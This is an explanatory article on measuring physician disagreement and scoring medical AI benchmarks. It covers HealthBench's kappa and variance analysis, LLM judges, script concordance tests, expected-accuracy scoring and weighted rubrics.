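Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, report that doctors disagreed on 22.5% of cases and that 77% of all marks were passes. Those two figures are enough to estimate kappa:

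1. The doctors agreed on 77.5% of cases, so observed agreement is 0.775.
2. If two doctors each passed 77% of replies at random, both would pass 0.77 × 0.77 = 0.593 of them and both would fail 0.23 × 0.23 = 0.053. Chance agreement is therefore 0.646.
3. Kappa is (0.775 − 0.646) ÷ (1 − 0.646), or about 0.36.

The result is approximate because about 6% of cases had three to five graders, and any dissent among them counted as disagreement. The calculation also assumes that every doctor passes replies at the same rate.

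Kappa depends on how evenly the verdicts split between pass and fail. If doctors had passed half of the replies and still agreed on 77.5% of them, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.55. Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement for a pass-or-fail mark as twice the pass rate times the fail rate. For HealthBench that is 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.354, which gives an AC1 of 0.65, compared with a kappa of 0.36 for the same marks.

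A single agreement figure may not prove that grading is reliable. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a test built from Chinese online consultations, a physician panel and GPT-5 marked the same replies. Their agreement, measured by AC1, was 0.768 on criteria for things a reply should include and 0.920 on criteria for things it should avoid. The second figure may be high partly because the faults are rare, since graders who hardly ever find one will agree nearly all the time.

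### Where the HealthBench disagreement comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. In each judgment, a physician marked whether a reply in a conversation met one criterion. The judgments covered 29,511 combinations of conversation, reply and criterion. The criteria were the 34 on which HealthBench's physicians had strongly agreed.

They modelled each mark as the sum of an overall average, an adjustment for the doctor, an adjustment for the criterion, and whatever was left over. They then calculated how much each part contributed to the variance, a measure of how widely the marks spread.

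| Source of variance | Share | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor | 2.4% | Some doctors are stricter than others |
| The criterion | 15.8% | Some criteria are harder to meet than others |
| Everything else | 81.8% | The particular reply, and how a particular doctor read it |

Differences in how strict the doctors were explained little of their disagreement. A doctor one standard deviation more lenient than average would have passed only about seven more replies in every 100. Removing the marks of seven unusually strict or lenient doctors changed the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Choosing graders more carefully would therefore do little to reduce disagreement.

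Some of the 81.8% that Borgohain and Mariathas treat as noise in the doctors' judgment is real variation between replies. For example, if one reply tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance and another doesn't, both doctors would pass the first and fail the second. The model has no term for this variation, so it is counted in the remainder. Kappa gives a rough estimate of its size, because when two graders pass replies at the same rate, kappa equals the share of variance they have in common. Of the 36% that the doctors share, the criterion accounts for about 16 points, which leaves about 20 for differences between replies that both doctors noticed. The other 61 or so points of the 81.8% are disagreement between doctors about the same reply.

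The researchers found little that explained these splits. No two medical specialties differed reliably in how often their questions divided the graders. Doctors agreed no more often when grading within their own specialty, but this is a weak test because the researchers had to infer each doctor's specialty from the cases that doctor received. Criteria that called for a value judgement produced slightly more disagreement, but the wording of criteria and the length of replies explained only 1.2% of the variation. A program trained on these surface features to predict which cases would divide the graders scored 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Programs that used a numerical summary of the full text did no better than guessing.

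Doctors disagree most about answers of middling quality and rarely about plainly good or bad ones. This is partly a result of the method, since the researchers measured quality by the same doctors' pass rate.

### Missing context and real uncertainty

Borgohain and Mariathas call the uncertainty in an underspecified question reducible, because another sentence from the user could remove it. Irreducible uncertainty remains when the facts are complete but medicine has no settled answer, as with a child whose tonsillitis is just below the level at which trials showed that surgery helps.

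A separate group of physicians had already labelled some HealthBench conversations by type of uncertainty, so the researchers could compare how often graders disagreed on each type.

| Type of uncertainty in the question | Cases | Graders disagreed | Odds of disagreement, relative to no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

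The odds of a split are the number of splits divided by the number of agreements. They are 28.0 ÷ 72.0 = 0.39 for questions with missing context and 13.2 ÷ 86.8 = 0.15 for questions with no uncertainty, so the odds are about 2.55 times as high for questions with missing context.

The type of uncertainty explains only 3.4% of the variation in whether graders disagree, but it could still matter in practice. Across all 8,526 cases in the table, graders disagreed about 19% of the time. If adding the missing facts brought the third group down to the level of the first, the overall rate would fall by nearly a third, to about 13%. This assumes that the missing facts caused the extra disagreement, but vague questions may also attract replies that are harder to grade for other reasons.

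### Does this undermine the case for several answers?

In HealthBench, doctors didn't disagree more on questions that medicine hasn't settled, as we might expect them to if medicine often has more than one defensible answer. The plausible range for the odds ratio, 0.82 to 1.25, allows only a modest effect. At first sight, this suggests that medical questions have several defensible answers mostly because they are badly written.

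The graders were checking replies against criteria, though, not choosing treatments. For an unsettled question, a natural criterion is whether the reply admits the uncertainty. A doctor who would operate on the child with tonsillitis and one who would wait can agree that a reply hedges properly if it describes the evidence as unclear and offers both options. Of HealthBench's seven groups of criteria, those about hedging had the lowest disagreement rate, at 19.2%, compared with 30.0% for those about asking for more context.

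The choice of criteria also favoured agreement. All 34 had already passed a test of physician consensus, which a criterion such as "recommends surgery" would probably have failed because doctors differ on it. Physicians also had to agree that a question was irreducibly uncertain before it got that label, so the middle row may be missing questions where they disagreed about this.

Most cases also had too few graders to show whether the disagreements reflect two schools of thought. About 94% had exactly two, so nearly every disagreement is one against one. A 13.4% split rate could mean that about seven doctors in 100 would dissent on each reply, or that about a quarter of the replies divide the profession in half while everyone agrees on the rest. Only the second pattern would look like two schools of thought.

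The 22.5% disagreement rate is not evidence that more than a fifth of medical questions have several good answers, because it measures disagreement about grading rather than about care. Better evidence that some questions do is that guideline panels reading the same trials make different recommendations, which these grades don't measure.

### Panels in China and at Stanford

Chinese physicians agreed more closely when their criteria were more concrete. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a test of 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each, many of which specify a drug, a dose or a laboratory threshold. Two separate groups of physicians graded 11 models' answers to 250 of the cases, giving 82,500 pairs of decisions. One group had 90 physicians, 80 of them residents, and the other had 45, nearly all attending physicians.

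Zheng and colleagues report agreement as macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" marks. It averaged 0.772 and ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on which model wrote the replies. When two groups pass replies at similar rates, as these did (51.0% and 54.3%), macro-F1 is roughly halfway between kappa and 1. The Chinese results therefore correspond to a kappa of about 0.41 to 0.67, compared with 0.36 for HealthBench.

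The concrete criteria probably explain some of the gap, but each Chinese group also had checkers, who may have caught annotators' careless marks before the comparison. Agreement was lowest on replies from Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Zheng and colleagues found that the contested replies were often plausible overall but left something implicit, such as when to go to hospital or who shouldn't take the drug. Doctors differ on whether to give credit for what a reply only implies. But different doctors marked different models, so some of the variation between models may come from the graders.

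Researchers at Stanford and Microsoft found lower agreement on broader scales in *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025). Twenty clinicians rated AI answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity. Agreement was measured by the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters put the answers in the same order with the same gaps between scores, and near 0 when their ratings are unrelated. Pairs of clinicians averaged 0.43. A jury of three language models reached 0.47 with the clinicians, and Bedi and colleagues concluded that the jury agreed with clinicians more than clinicians agreed with each other.

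That conclusion is weak. It rests on 56 answers, and the plausible range for the jury's figure runs from 0.10 to 0.69. BERTScore, which has no medical judgement, also scored higher than the clinicians, at 0.44. The jury did better than the clinicians on answers to patients' questions but worse on notes of consultations, at 0.31 against 0.46. The comparison also favoured the jury, because Bedi and colleagues measured it against the clinicians' average rating but measured the clinicians against one another. An average is easier to agree with because individual raters' quirks partly cancel out.

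### Reading the same biopsy twice

Graders may disagree with their own earlier judgments as well as with their colleagues. The best evidence of disagreement comes from pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue under a microscope. *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) compared 6,900 readings with diagnoses agreed by three experts. The readings matched 75.3% of the time overall, and 96% of the time for invasive cancer, but only 48% of the time for atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous. Before the three experts conferred, they had all independently reached the same diagnosis in only 75% of cases, according to HealthDay's *Accuracy high for pathologists interpreting breast biopsy*.

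The overall figure depends heavily on which biopsies the researchers chose. Atypia made up 30% of the test, according to EBSCO's *Atypical Hyperplasia on Breast Biopsy may be Misinterpreted by Experienced Pathologists*, far more than a pathologist would normally see. The ASCO Post reports that disagreement fell from about 25% to about 8% when a later analysis applied the results to the mix of biopsies found among American women in their fifties. Selecting difficult questions for a benchmark lowers graders' agreement in the same way, so low agreement may reflect the selection more than the graders.

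In a follow-up, *Diagnostic Reproducibility* (2017), pathologists read the same 60 slides twice, at least nine months apart. A pathologist's second reading matched the first for 92% of invasive cancers, 84% of early cancers confined to the milk ducts, and 53% of atypia, according to *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*. On atypia, pathologists agreed with their own first readings about as often as they agreed with the experts. Much of the disagreement over this diagnosis must therefore come from inconsistency rather than different schools of thought.

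No doctor graded the same HealthBench case twice, so nobody has measured how consistent each doctor's grading is. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest, from the biopsy results, that inconsistency could account for 20% to 40% of the variance they couldn't explain. This is a guess, because deciding whether cells look abnormal is very different from deciding whether a paragraph mentions a warning sign.

### The limit on an automated judge

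An LLM judge can't agree with every doctor when the doctors disagree with each other. Imagine a judge that always gives the verdict most doctors would give. It would still clash with any single doctor who held the minority view, and how often that happened would depend on how the disagreement was spread. For HealthBench, there are two extremes:

- **Disagreement concentrated in some replies.** Doctors would be evenly divided on 45% of replies and unanimous on the rest. Two doctors would then split on half of the 45%, which gives the observed 22.5%. The ideal judge would match a single doctor 77.5% of the time.
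- **Disagreement spread evenly.** About 13 doctors in 100 would dissent on every reply, since 2 × 0.13 × 0.87 is also about 22.5%. The ideal judge would match a single doctor 87% of the time.

The real limit lies somewhere between these figures. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that this limit explains why HealthBench's own judge, GPT-4.1, reached a macro-F1 of only 0.709 against physicians, who scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme. But a judge that agrees with doctors as often as they agree among themselves has reached the limit only at the first extreme. Anywhere else, it could still agree with doctors more often than a typical doctor does.

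Some language models have agreed with physicians' judgments more closely than other physicians did. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, a jury of ten language models voted on whether clinical summaries contained particular facts. Its kappa against the majority vote of seven physicians was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician, but this advantage almost disappeared on summaries from a second system. Zheng and colleagues trained a small model on physicians' marks. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.844 against one Chinese group of physicians and 0.808 against the other, while the two groups averaged 0.772 against each other. A model trained this way can learn what physicians have in common without copying each one's mistakes.

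The limit also varies by criterion. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a senior ophthalmologist and a resident rated AI answers to questions about eyes, with a kappa of 0.66 for accuracy and 0.57 for completeness. The LLM judge agreed with the senior doctor more than the resident did on accuracy (0.79) but less on completeness (0.44). In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge that sorted answers to surgery questions into four explicit categories reached a kappa of 0.85 with physicians. A single agreement figure for a whole benchmark can therefore hide criteria on which the judge agrees poorly with doctors.

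Disagreement among physicians doesn't explain every error by an AI judge. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, collected 9,217 physician scores from seven earlier studies. On one set of cases about managing patients, physicians agreed with each other on 95% of scores, and the best of three leading models agreed with them on 84%. On four historic diagnostic cases with a 19-point scale, agreement was 67% among physicians, 68% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 30% for GPT-5 and 28% for Claude Opus 4.6. All three models used the same scale, so physicians' disagreement can't explain why two of them did so much worse.

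Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, found similar failures in six open models that judged German hospital documents. Experts agreed almost perfectly on which of two discharge summaries seemed more like a human's work, with a Gwet coefficient of 0.93. The judges' coefficients ranged from 0.12 to 0.81. When the judges rated documents on a scale, their scores differed most from the experts' where the experts were unanimous. This is less clear evidence than the discharge summaries, because the measure is strict on unanimous cases, as Pakull and colleagues note, and the judges' average error was slightly smaller on those cases.

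### Why agreement is not truth

Buckley and colleagues showed that training a judge on physicians' scores can raise its agreement with them. They trained PrecepTron, a judge based on an open model, on scores from between two and 46 cases per task. Its agreement with physicians rose from 82% to 92% on difficult published diagnoses and from 46% to 61% on the historic cases. They point out that researchers could use the same technique to replace one panel's preferences with another's, for example by training on specialists' scores instead of generalists'. That would be useful for adapting a test to a new country, but the judge also learns the panel's habits, so high agreement shows whose preferences it has learned. The researchers suspect that PrecepTron gave one doubtful diagnosis full marks because the doctors whose scores it learned from were lenient.

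Judges can also agree with one another and all be too generous. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four LLM judges and two clinicians assessed whether replies to 50 questions showed appropriate uncertainty. All four judges passed more replies than the stricter clinician did, and the gap was widest on questions whose facts didn't settle the answer. Adding an equally lenient fifth judge would have made the verdict look more reliable without making it more accurate. The stricter clinician may have been too strict, and counting votes wouldn't reveal that either.

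Testing whether a panel is right requires evidence from outside the panel, such as a later test result, a patient's outcome or a more careful review. Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, used a more careful review. Pairs of specialists agreed on diagnoses for 300 patients at a large public hospital in Johannesburg, and ten AI models diagnosed the same patients. The most senior doctors then settled 20 cases on which the models and the specialists disagreed most. When scored against the senior doctors' diagnoses, nine of the ten models did better than the original specialists.

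The result is little evidence of whether models or specialists are better in general. Bassett and colleagues chose cases where the two disagreed, so any mistakes by the specialists were likely to be concentrated there. The senior doctors also saw both sets of diagnoses and may have found the models' versions persuasive. But if the senior doctors were right in even some of the 20 cases, a judge who always agreed with the first panels would have marked the better diagnosis wrong in those cases.

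## Scoring against the spread of expert opinion

When experts disagree, a benchmark can award marks for each answer according to how many experts chose it, instead of using one reference answer. Medical educators introduced a test of this kind for students in the late 1990s, and researchers have since tried it on AI systems.

### The script concordance test

The script concordance test measures how well someone interprets new information about a patient when the case is unclear. In *Script Concordance Testing*, a guide for medical teachers, Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2013) describe "scripts" as the organised knowledge of an illness that a doctor recalls on meeting a patient. Students whose scripts are closer to those of experienced clinicians should more often judge a new finding the way those clinicians do.

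One case in the guide describes a 58-year-old woman who has had bouts of vertigo for two weeks and feels well in between. The student first supposes that the cause is benign paroxysmal positional vertigo, a harmless inner-ear condition triggered by head movements. The student then learns that each bout lasts 30 minutes and rates how this affects the diagnosis, from −2 (ruled out or almost ruled out) through 0 (neither more nor less likely) to +2 (certain or almost certain). Other questions use the same format for tests and treatments, such as whether to operate on a narrowed artery in the neck after finding that the opposite one is narrowed too.

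A panel of experienced clinicians takes the same test, each working alone. The credit for an option is the number of panellists who chose it, divided by the number who chose the most popular option. Suppose that ten panellists answer the vertigo question. Bouts of positional vertigo usually last less than a minute, so most of them count the finding against the diagnosis:

| Judgement | Votes | Credit |
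|---|---|---|
| −2 | 6 | 6 ÷ 6 = 1 |
| −1 | 3 | 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 ÷ 6 = 0.17 |
| +1 or +2 | 0 | 0 |

Experts don't get full marks on such a test. On this question, the panellists' average score would be 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17, or about 0.77. A student who always chose the most popular answer would outscore almost every member of the panel. Examiners therefore judge students against the panel's average, and one proposed pass mark is two standard deviations below it.

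The panel's answers also help examiners choose questions. If everyone agrees, the question works like ordinary multiple choice. If the votes scatter across the scale, the question is probably too vague. The best questions have one popular answer and some votes for nearby answers. In published studies, examiners have thrown out up to a quarter of their questions after seeing the results.

Scores rise with experience, but not by much. In *Construct validity of script concordance testing*, 13 general practitioners averaged 70.4 and 105 students 64.9, a gap smaller than one standard deviation of the students' scores. The rise is weaker evidence of the test's validity than it looks, because experienced doctors wrote the answer key and would tend to agree with it even if they shared only habits.

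### Language models on 750 questions

Liam McCoy and colleagues turned the test into an AI benchmark, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They collected 750 questions from ten sets, nine of them previously unreleased, covering several countries and specialties. The researchers compared ten models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians, and PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises the results. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%, ahead of GPT-4o at 63.9%. DeepSeek R1 scored 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1%. The best models matched or beat the students on several exams, but none reached the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

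These scores are well below what the same models get on multiple-choice exams, and training a model to reason at length didn't reliably help. An earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, found that o1-preview, a reasoning model, scored lower than GPT-4o, although o1-preview does better on other medical benchmarks. The reasoning models chose −2 and +2 too often. They also often failed to dismiss irrelevant findings. About 30% of the questions contained one, and the models treated it as significant roughly 90% of the time, according to *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, The Gateway's interview with McCoy.

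All ten models are more than a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a later test in the same style, includes newer ones. Emergency physicians wrote its 194 cases from real hospital notes, and each finding in a case builds on the last. Two physicians rated every step independently and chose the same point on the scale only 52.6% of the time. A third then settled the differences, so the answer key is a single consensus rating and the original spread doesn't affect the score. The penalty still grows with distance from the consensus, so a model that answers −2 when the consensus is +2 loses four times as much as one that answers +1. The script concordance test counts only votes, so both answers would earn nothing if no panellist had chosen them.

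### Always choosing the middle

The scoring rule may have lowered the models' scores. Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance*, showed that the extreme points of the scale earn less credit on average than those near the middle. Whether a panel leans towards +1 or −1, a few members usually choose 0, so an answer of 0 earns partial credit on many questions. Lineberry and colleagues reanalysed one published test and found that examinees could greatly raise their scores by never choosing −2 or +2. Someone who answered 0 to every question would have outscored most of the people who took the test properly. They concluded that nobody should recommend this kind of scoring.

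That test had a panel of only eight. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test*, repeated the exercise on three tests with larger panels:

| Test | Panel | Real examinees' average | Score for answering 0 every time | Average for random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation oncology | 42 | 59.3 | 52.2 | 35.8 |
| Neurology | 16 | 67.9 | 53.2 | 35.9 |
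| General surgery | 21 | 68.1 | 51.7 | 42.6 |

With larger panels, answering 0 every time no longer beats most examinees, but it still scores far higher than guessing. In radiation oncology, it scored slightly above the 70 medical students' average of 51.6. It would also have passed two of the three tests with a pass mark two standard deviations below the examinees' average. Lubarsky and colleagues found no sign that real examinees used this strategy.

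Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 52.1%, about what a program that always answered 0 would have scored on any of the three tests. The comparison is rough because McCoy's questions are different, but about 30% of them include an irrelevant finding, close to the 24% to 29% of questions on which the three panels favoured 0. A model that tends to give extreme answers will lose marks partly for its style, as a bold student would, but its failure to ignore irrelevant findings is a fault however the test is scored.

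Lubarsky and colleagues propose limiting the number of questions on which the panel's most common answer is 0. When they cut these from 22 to six in the radiation oncology test, the score for always answering 0 fell from 52.2 to 34.4, just over two standard deviations below the new average for real examinees. But these are the questions that test whether someone can recognise an irrelevant finding, which is where McCoy's models did worst. An AI benchmark could keep them, report them separately and publish the score for always answering 0 beside the models' scores. The risk of gaming is greater with AI than with students, because developers can train a model against a scoring rule and may unintentionally teach it to answer 0.

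### Keeping the panel's proportions

The script concordance test gives the most popular answer full marks, even if only 40% of the panel chose it. Another approach scores each answer by the share of the panel that chose it, which is also the chance that it would match a panellist picked at random. The average of these scores over all the questions is the system's expected accuracy.

Take a test of 100 questions, each with two possible answers on which the panel splits 60/40. Majority voting treats the answer with 60% as right and the other as wrong. The three scoring rules give very different pictures of the same systems:

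| How the system answers | Majority voting | Expected accuracy | Script concordance credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always sides with the 60% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Sides with each group as often as the doctors do | 60% | 52% | 87% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 83% |
| Always sides with the 40% | 0% | 40% | 67% |

Majority voting exaggerates the difference between the top and bottom rows, where both systems give answers that many experts share. Expected accuracy reduces that difference to 20 points, but it also puts a doctor-like system only two points ahead of a coin flip and limits the highest possible score to 60%. Readers need to see that limit next to the result, or they will mistake the best possible score for a poor one.

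*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses "expected accuracy" for the score a doctor should get when marked against the majority answer. If 60% of doctors choose that answer, a new doctor will choose it about 60% of the time. On 100 such questions, the chance that this doctor matches the majority on at least 80 is about one in 60,000. If 90% of doctors agree on each question, the chance is 99%. A human expert may therefore score low only because the questions were contentious.

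They checked this on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled for nine findings, such as an enlarged heart. Three other radiologists served as the human comparison. When the first five were unanimous or nearly so, the other three matched the majority label 95% of the time. When the first five split three to two, the other three matched the majority 63% of the time, close to the predicted 60%.

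The split cases also hid the AI models' weaknesses. One task was to spot support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. On images where the panel agreed, radiologists had an F1 score of 0.98, and Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 were more than 22 points behind. On images that split the panel three to two, the radiologists fell to 0.72, while the models scored about 0.76. Averaging the two groups together could make a weak model look like an expert. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by level of expert agreement and relying mainly on the high-agreement cases.

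#### Skin conditions without a single label

Dermatology makes the problem harder because doctors looking at a photograph of a rash often rank several possible conditions. Researchers usually turn the ranks into weights, add them up and treat the condition with the highest total as the correct diagnosis. Suppose two dermatologists put eczema first and psoriasis second, and a third lists only psoriasis. If a first place counts 1 and a second place ½, the two conditions tie at 2, and choosing either one as the correct diagnosis would be arbitrary.

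David Stutz and colleagues at Google (2023) replaced the single label with a statistical model of the dermatologists' lists. The model produces many plausible sets of weights for the possible diagnoses in each photograph, and the researchers scored an AI system against all of them to get a range of results. They separated uncertainty caused by unreliable annotations, which more or better dermatologists could fix, from uncertainty caused by photographs that don't show enough to decide. Many photographs had no clear label, and scoring against a single label made the AI system look considerably better than it was. In related work, Stutz and colleagues showed how a system can express uncertainty by giving a set of diagnoses with a stated level of confidence instead of a single diagnosis.

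### When the ranking of models changes

Scoring by proportions can also change which system scores higher. Suppose a test has 50 questions on which the panel is unanimous and 50 on which it splits 60/40. System A answers every unanimous question correctly and gives the minority's answer on every split one. System B gets 12 of the unanimous questions wrong but gives the majority's answer on every split one. Majority voting gives A 50% and B 88%, while expected accuracy gives A 70% and B 68%. Under majority voting, B gains enough from guessing which way a divided panel would lean to outweigh 12 answers that no expert would have given.

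Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, found such changes with real data. Majority voting treats an image that six of ten experts called positive the same as one that all ten did. They instead counted the first image as 0.6 positive and 0.4 negative. This changed which of four image-recognition networks ranked first on several skin-lesion and chest X-ray tasks. On some of these, the winner was VGG-16, the oldest of the four. In a separate test of methods for finding mislabelled images, the best method kept its place, but the runner-up dropped almost to the bottom. Rankings based on proportions were also more stable when the researchers randomly resampled the annotations.

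The models were image classifiers answering yes-or-no questions, so the results don't show how often chatbot rankings would change on treatment questions. A changed ranking also doesn't prove that the new top-ranked model is better for patients, as Lionetti and colleagues acknowledge.

Majority voting also depends heavily on who is on the panel. If five doctors vote three to two and a benchmark keeps only three of them at random, the majority reverses in three of the ten possible selections. The share of votes for the original majority answer also varies, but it averages 60% across the ten, the same as in the full panel. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) aims to make scoring less sensitive to such changes. It estimates how strict and reliable each annotator is, calculates the probability that each answer is incorrect, partly correct or correct, and awards credit by those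 probabilities. In the paper's tests, which included summaries of medical research, its rankings held up better than those from majority voting when annotators dropped out.

This works well for careless or unusually harsh graders, but it assumes that each answer has one true level of quality, which annotators report more or less accurately. If a mostly British panel includes an American who consistently prefers doxycycline, the method could treat that doctor as unreliable and give their votes less weight.

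### Separating agreed cases from ambiguous ones

A benchmark can also score clear and unclear questions differently. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) asks how urgently a patient needs care, with four possible answers: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. The cases come from five public collections that include HealthBench conversations and posts on a Reddit medical forum. Some cases already had suitable labels. Twenty emergency physicians rated the rest, five to a case, and could mark two neighbouring levels as equally acceptable.

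| Type of case | Number | How the benchmark scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors agree on one level | 527 | The answer must match it |
| Doctors agree that two neighbouring levels are acceptable | 170 | Either level counts as acceptable |
| Doctors are split | 217 | The model's repeated answers should resemble the spread of the doctors' votes |

The second row is especially useful because it separates doctors who agree that there are two good answers from doctors who can't agree on one. Majority voting loses that distinction. About a third of the 667 cases the physicians rated fell in the third row. Many came from patients' own posts, so some of the disagreement probably reflects missing facts.

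On the clear cases, Claude Opus 4.7 did best when it had to pick an urgency level, getting 85.3% correct. When it replied in ordinary conversation and a second model inferred the level from the reply, accuracy fell to 71.9%, and the share of replies that were less urgent than they should have been rose from 7.1% to 25.6%. On the split cases, none of the 12 models closely matched the doctors, and the models' answers generally varied less than the doctors' did.

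It is less clear that a model should match the spread. Suppose three of five doctors would send a patient to the emergency department and two would have the patient see a doctor within two days. A model could match them exactly by giving the first answer to 60% of people with the same symptoms and the second to the other 40%, but chance would then decide which advice each patient got. A model that consistently explains that the case is borderline and recommends the safer option would be more useful, but would score badly on this measure. The comparison does help to show overconfidence, since a model that always gives the same answer without a caveat fails to convey a real disagreement.

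### Whether votes measure more than popularity

The most obvious objection to these methods is that an answer can be popular among doctors and still be wrong. In the 1950s, a panel of surgeons would have given nearly full marks to radical mastectomy. Neither a panel's votes nor a reference answer written by one surgeon can reveal a mistake that the whole profession shares, but the votes at least record any dissent. The people who set up the panel can also overrule its vote where good trials have settled the question.

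Votes mean different things for different questions. "Does this finding make a stroke more likely?" has a true answer, even if nobody knows it for this patient. If experts judge independently and are right more often than wrong, the more popular answer is more likely to be true, so it makes sense to give it more credit. Even then, if some panellists choose +1 and others −1, both answers earn credit, although the finding can't make a stroke both more and less likely. Lineberry and colleagues criticise the scoring keys for logical inconsistencies.

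The choice between lumpectomy and mastectomy is a different kind of question. If 90% of a panel would recommend lumpectomy, that may reflect only what the panellists are used to, and is no reason to mark down a system that recommends mastectomy to a woman who lives far from a radiotherapy clinic. For choices like this, a benchmark should use the panel to identify the defensible answers and give each full credit, much as a RAND/UCLA panel can rate two treatments as appropriate. It can report separately how often a system gives the more common answer.

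The panellists should also give their reasons, as the physicians who annotated *ER-Reason* did. Scorers can then give full marks to an answer that only 10% of the panel chose if the reason for it is sound, and no marks to one that 40% chose without a sound reason.

### How many experts, and from where

Small panels give unreliable estimates of how opinion is divided. If doctors in general split 60/40, a panel of five will have a majority for the less popular answer 32% of the time. With 15 panellists, this still happens 21% of the time. Lubarsky and colleagues recommend at least 15 panellists for important exams and found little benefit beyond 20, but that advice concerns the reliability of a student's total score over many questions, so 15 votes may not be enough to settle a single question. AcuityBench has five votes per case, which is adequate for separating clear cases from disputed ones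 but gives only a rough idea of the spread of opinion.

Recruiting more doctors from the same hospital would only measure that hospital's habits more precisely. Suppose nine British doctors choose amoxicillin for the pneumonia question and one American chooses doxycycline. Doxycycline would earn 0.11 under the script concordance rule. On a panel of ten Americans, with six choosing amoxicillin and four choosing doxycycline, it would earn 0.67. The patient and the drug are the same, so the difference in credit comes entirely from the panel.

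If the question names a place, the panel should practise there. Lubarsky and colleagues already accept separate panels for exams that cover several specialties, and this would work for countries too. Specialty also matters for AcuityBench, because all its raters were emergency physicians. They may be more cautious than family doctors because they see the patients whose symptoms turned out to be serious, while family doctors see many more patients whose symptoms were not.

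### A dangerous answer with one vote

Proportional credit can reward an answer that would harm the patient. Suppose a patient has crushing chest pain, and nine of ten doctors choose "go to the emergency department" while the tenth misreads the case and chooses "stay at home." The tenth doctor's answer should earn nothing, but it earns 0.11 under the script concordance rule and 0.1 under expected accuracy.

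Deleting stray votes is easy and seems to do little harm to the exam. Lubarsky and colleagues describe a study that removed every vote more than two points away from the most popular answer. With more than 15 panellists, the scores were about as reliable as before. But an automatic rule can't distinguish a mistake from an insight, and a doctor who suggested ivacaftor for the woman with repeated pancreatitis might have been outvoted in the same way. It would be better to ask outlying panellists for their reasons and delete only the votes they can't justify. Panellists are more willing to take part if their answers are anonymous, and they can explain their votes without giving their names.

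Deleting the vote solves only a small part of the problem. Suppose a system sees 100 patients like the one with chest pain, sends 95 to the emergency department and tells five to stay at home, though they may be having heart attacks. It scores 95.6% with the stray vote in the key and 95% without it, which is almost full marks either way.

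## Rubrics and scales that grade by harm

Telling a patient with crushing chest pain to stay at home is a far worse mistake than choosing an unusual antibiotic, and a score should reflect that. Doctors can write a rubric that gives its criteria different points. They can also grade each reply, or each recommendation in it, by how much it could harm a patient who follows it.

### The arithmetic of a HealthBench score

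A reply's HealthBench score is the points it earns divided by the positive points available. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and the median conversation has 11 criteria.

Suppose a rubric for the pneumonia patient has two criteria, "names amoxicillin" (+7) and "says when to seek help" (+3), for a total of 10 points. The last column shows the result if the first criterion is instead "names a drug that a current guideline recommends".

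| Reply | "Names amoxicillin" | "Names a drug that a current guideline recommends" |
|---|---|---|
| Amoxicillin, and when to seek help | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Doxycycline, and when to seek help | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| An oral antibiotic, and when to seek help | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Ciprofloxacin, and when to seek help | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Doxycycline alone | 0 | 0.7 |

The narrow wording gives doxycycline and ciprofloxacin the same score. The broader wording gives them different scores only if the judge reads it as "recommends for this patient", because guidelines recommend ciprofloxacin for other infections. The safest wording lists the accepted drugs.

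The ciprofloxacin reply still scores the same as the vague answer. A doctor could fix this by adding a negative criterion, such as "recommends a fluoroquinolone without a reason", worth −8 points. The ciprofloxacin reply would then score (3 − 8) ÷ 10, or −0.5.

According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), the official method lets a single conversation score below zero and limits only the final average to between 0 and 1. The pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) instead raises each negative score to 0 before averaging, which removes part of the penalty for a dangerous reply.

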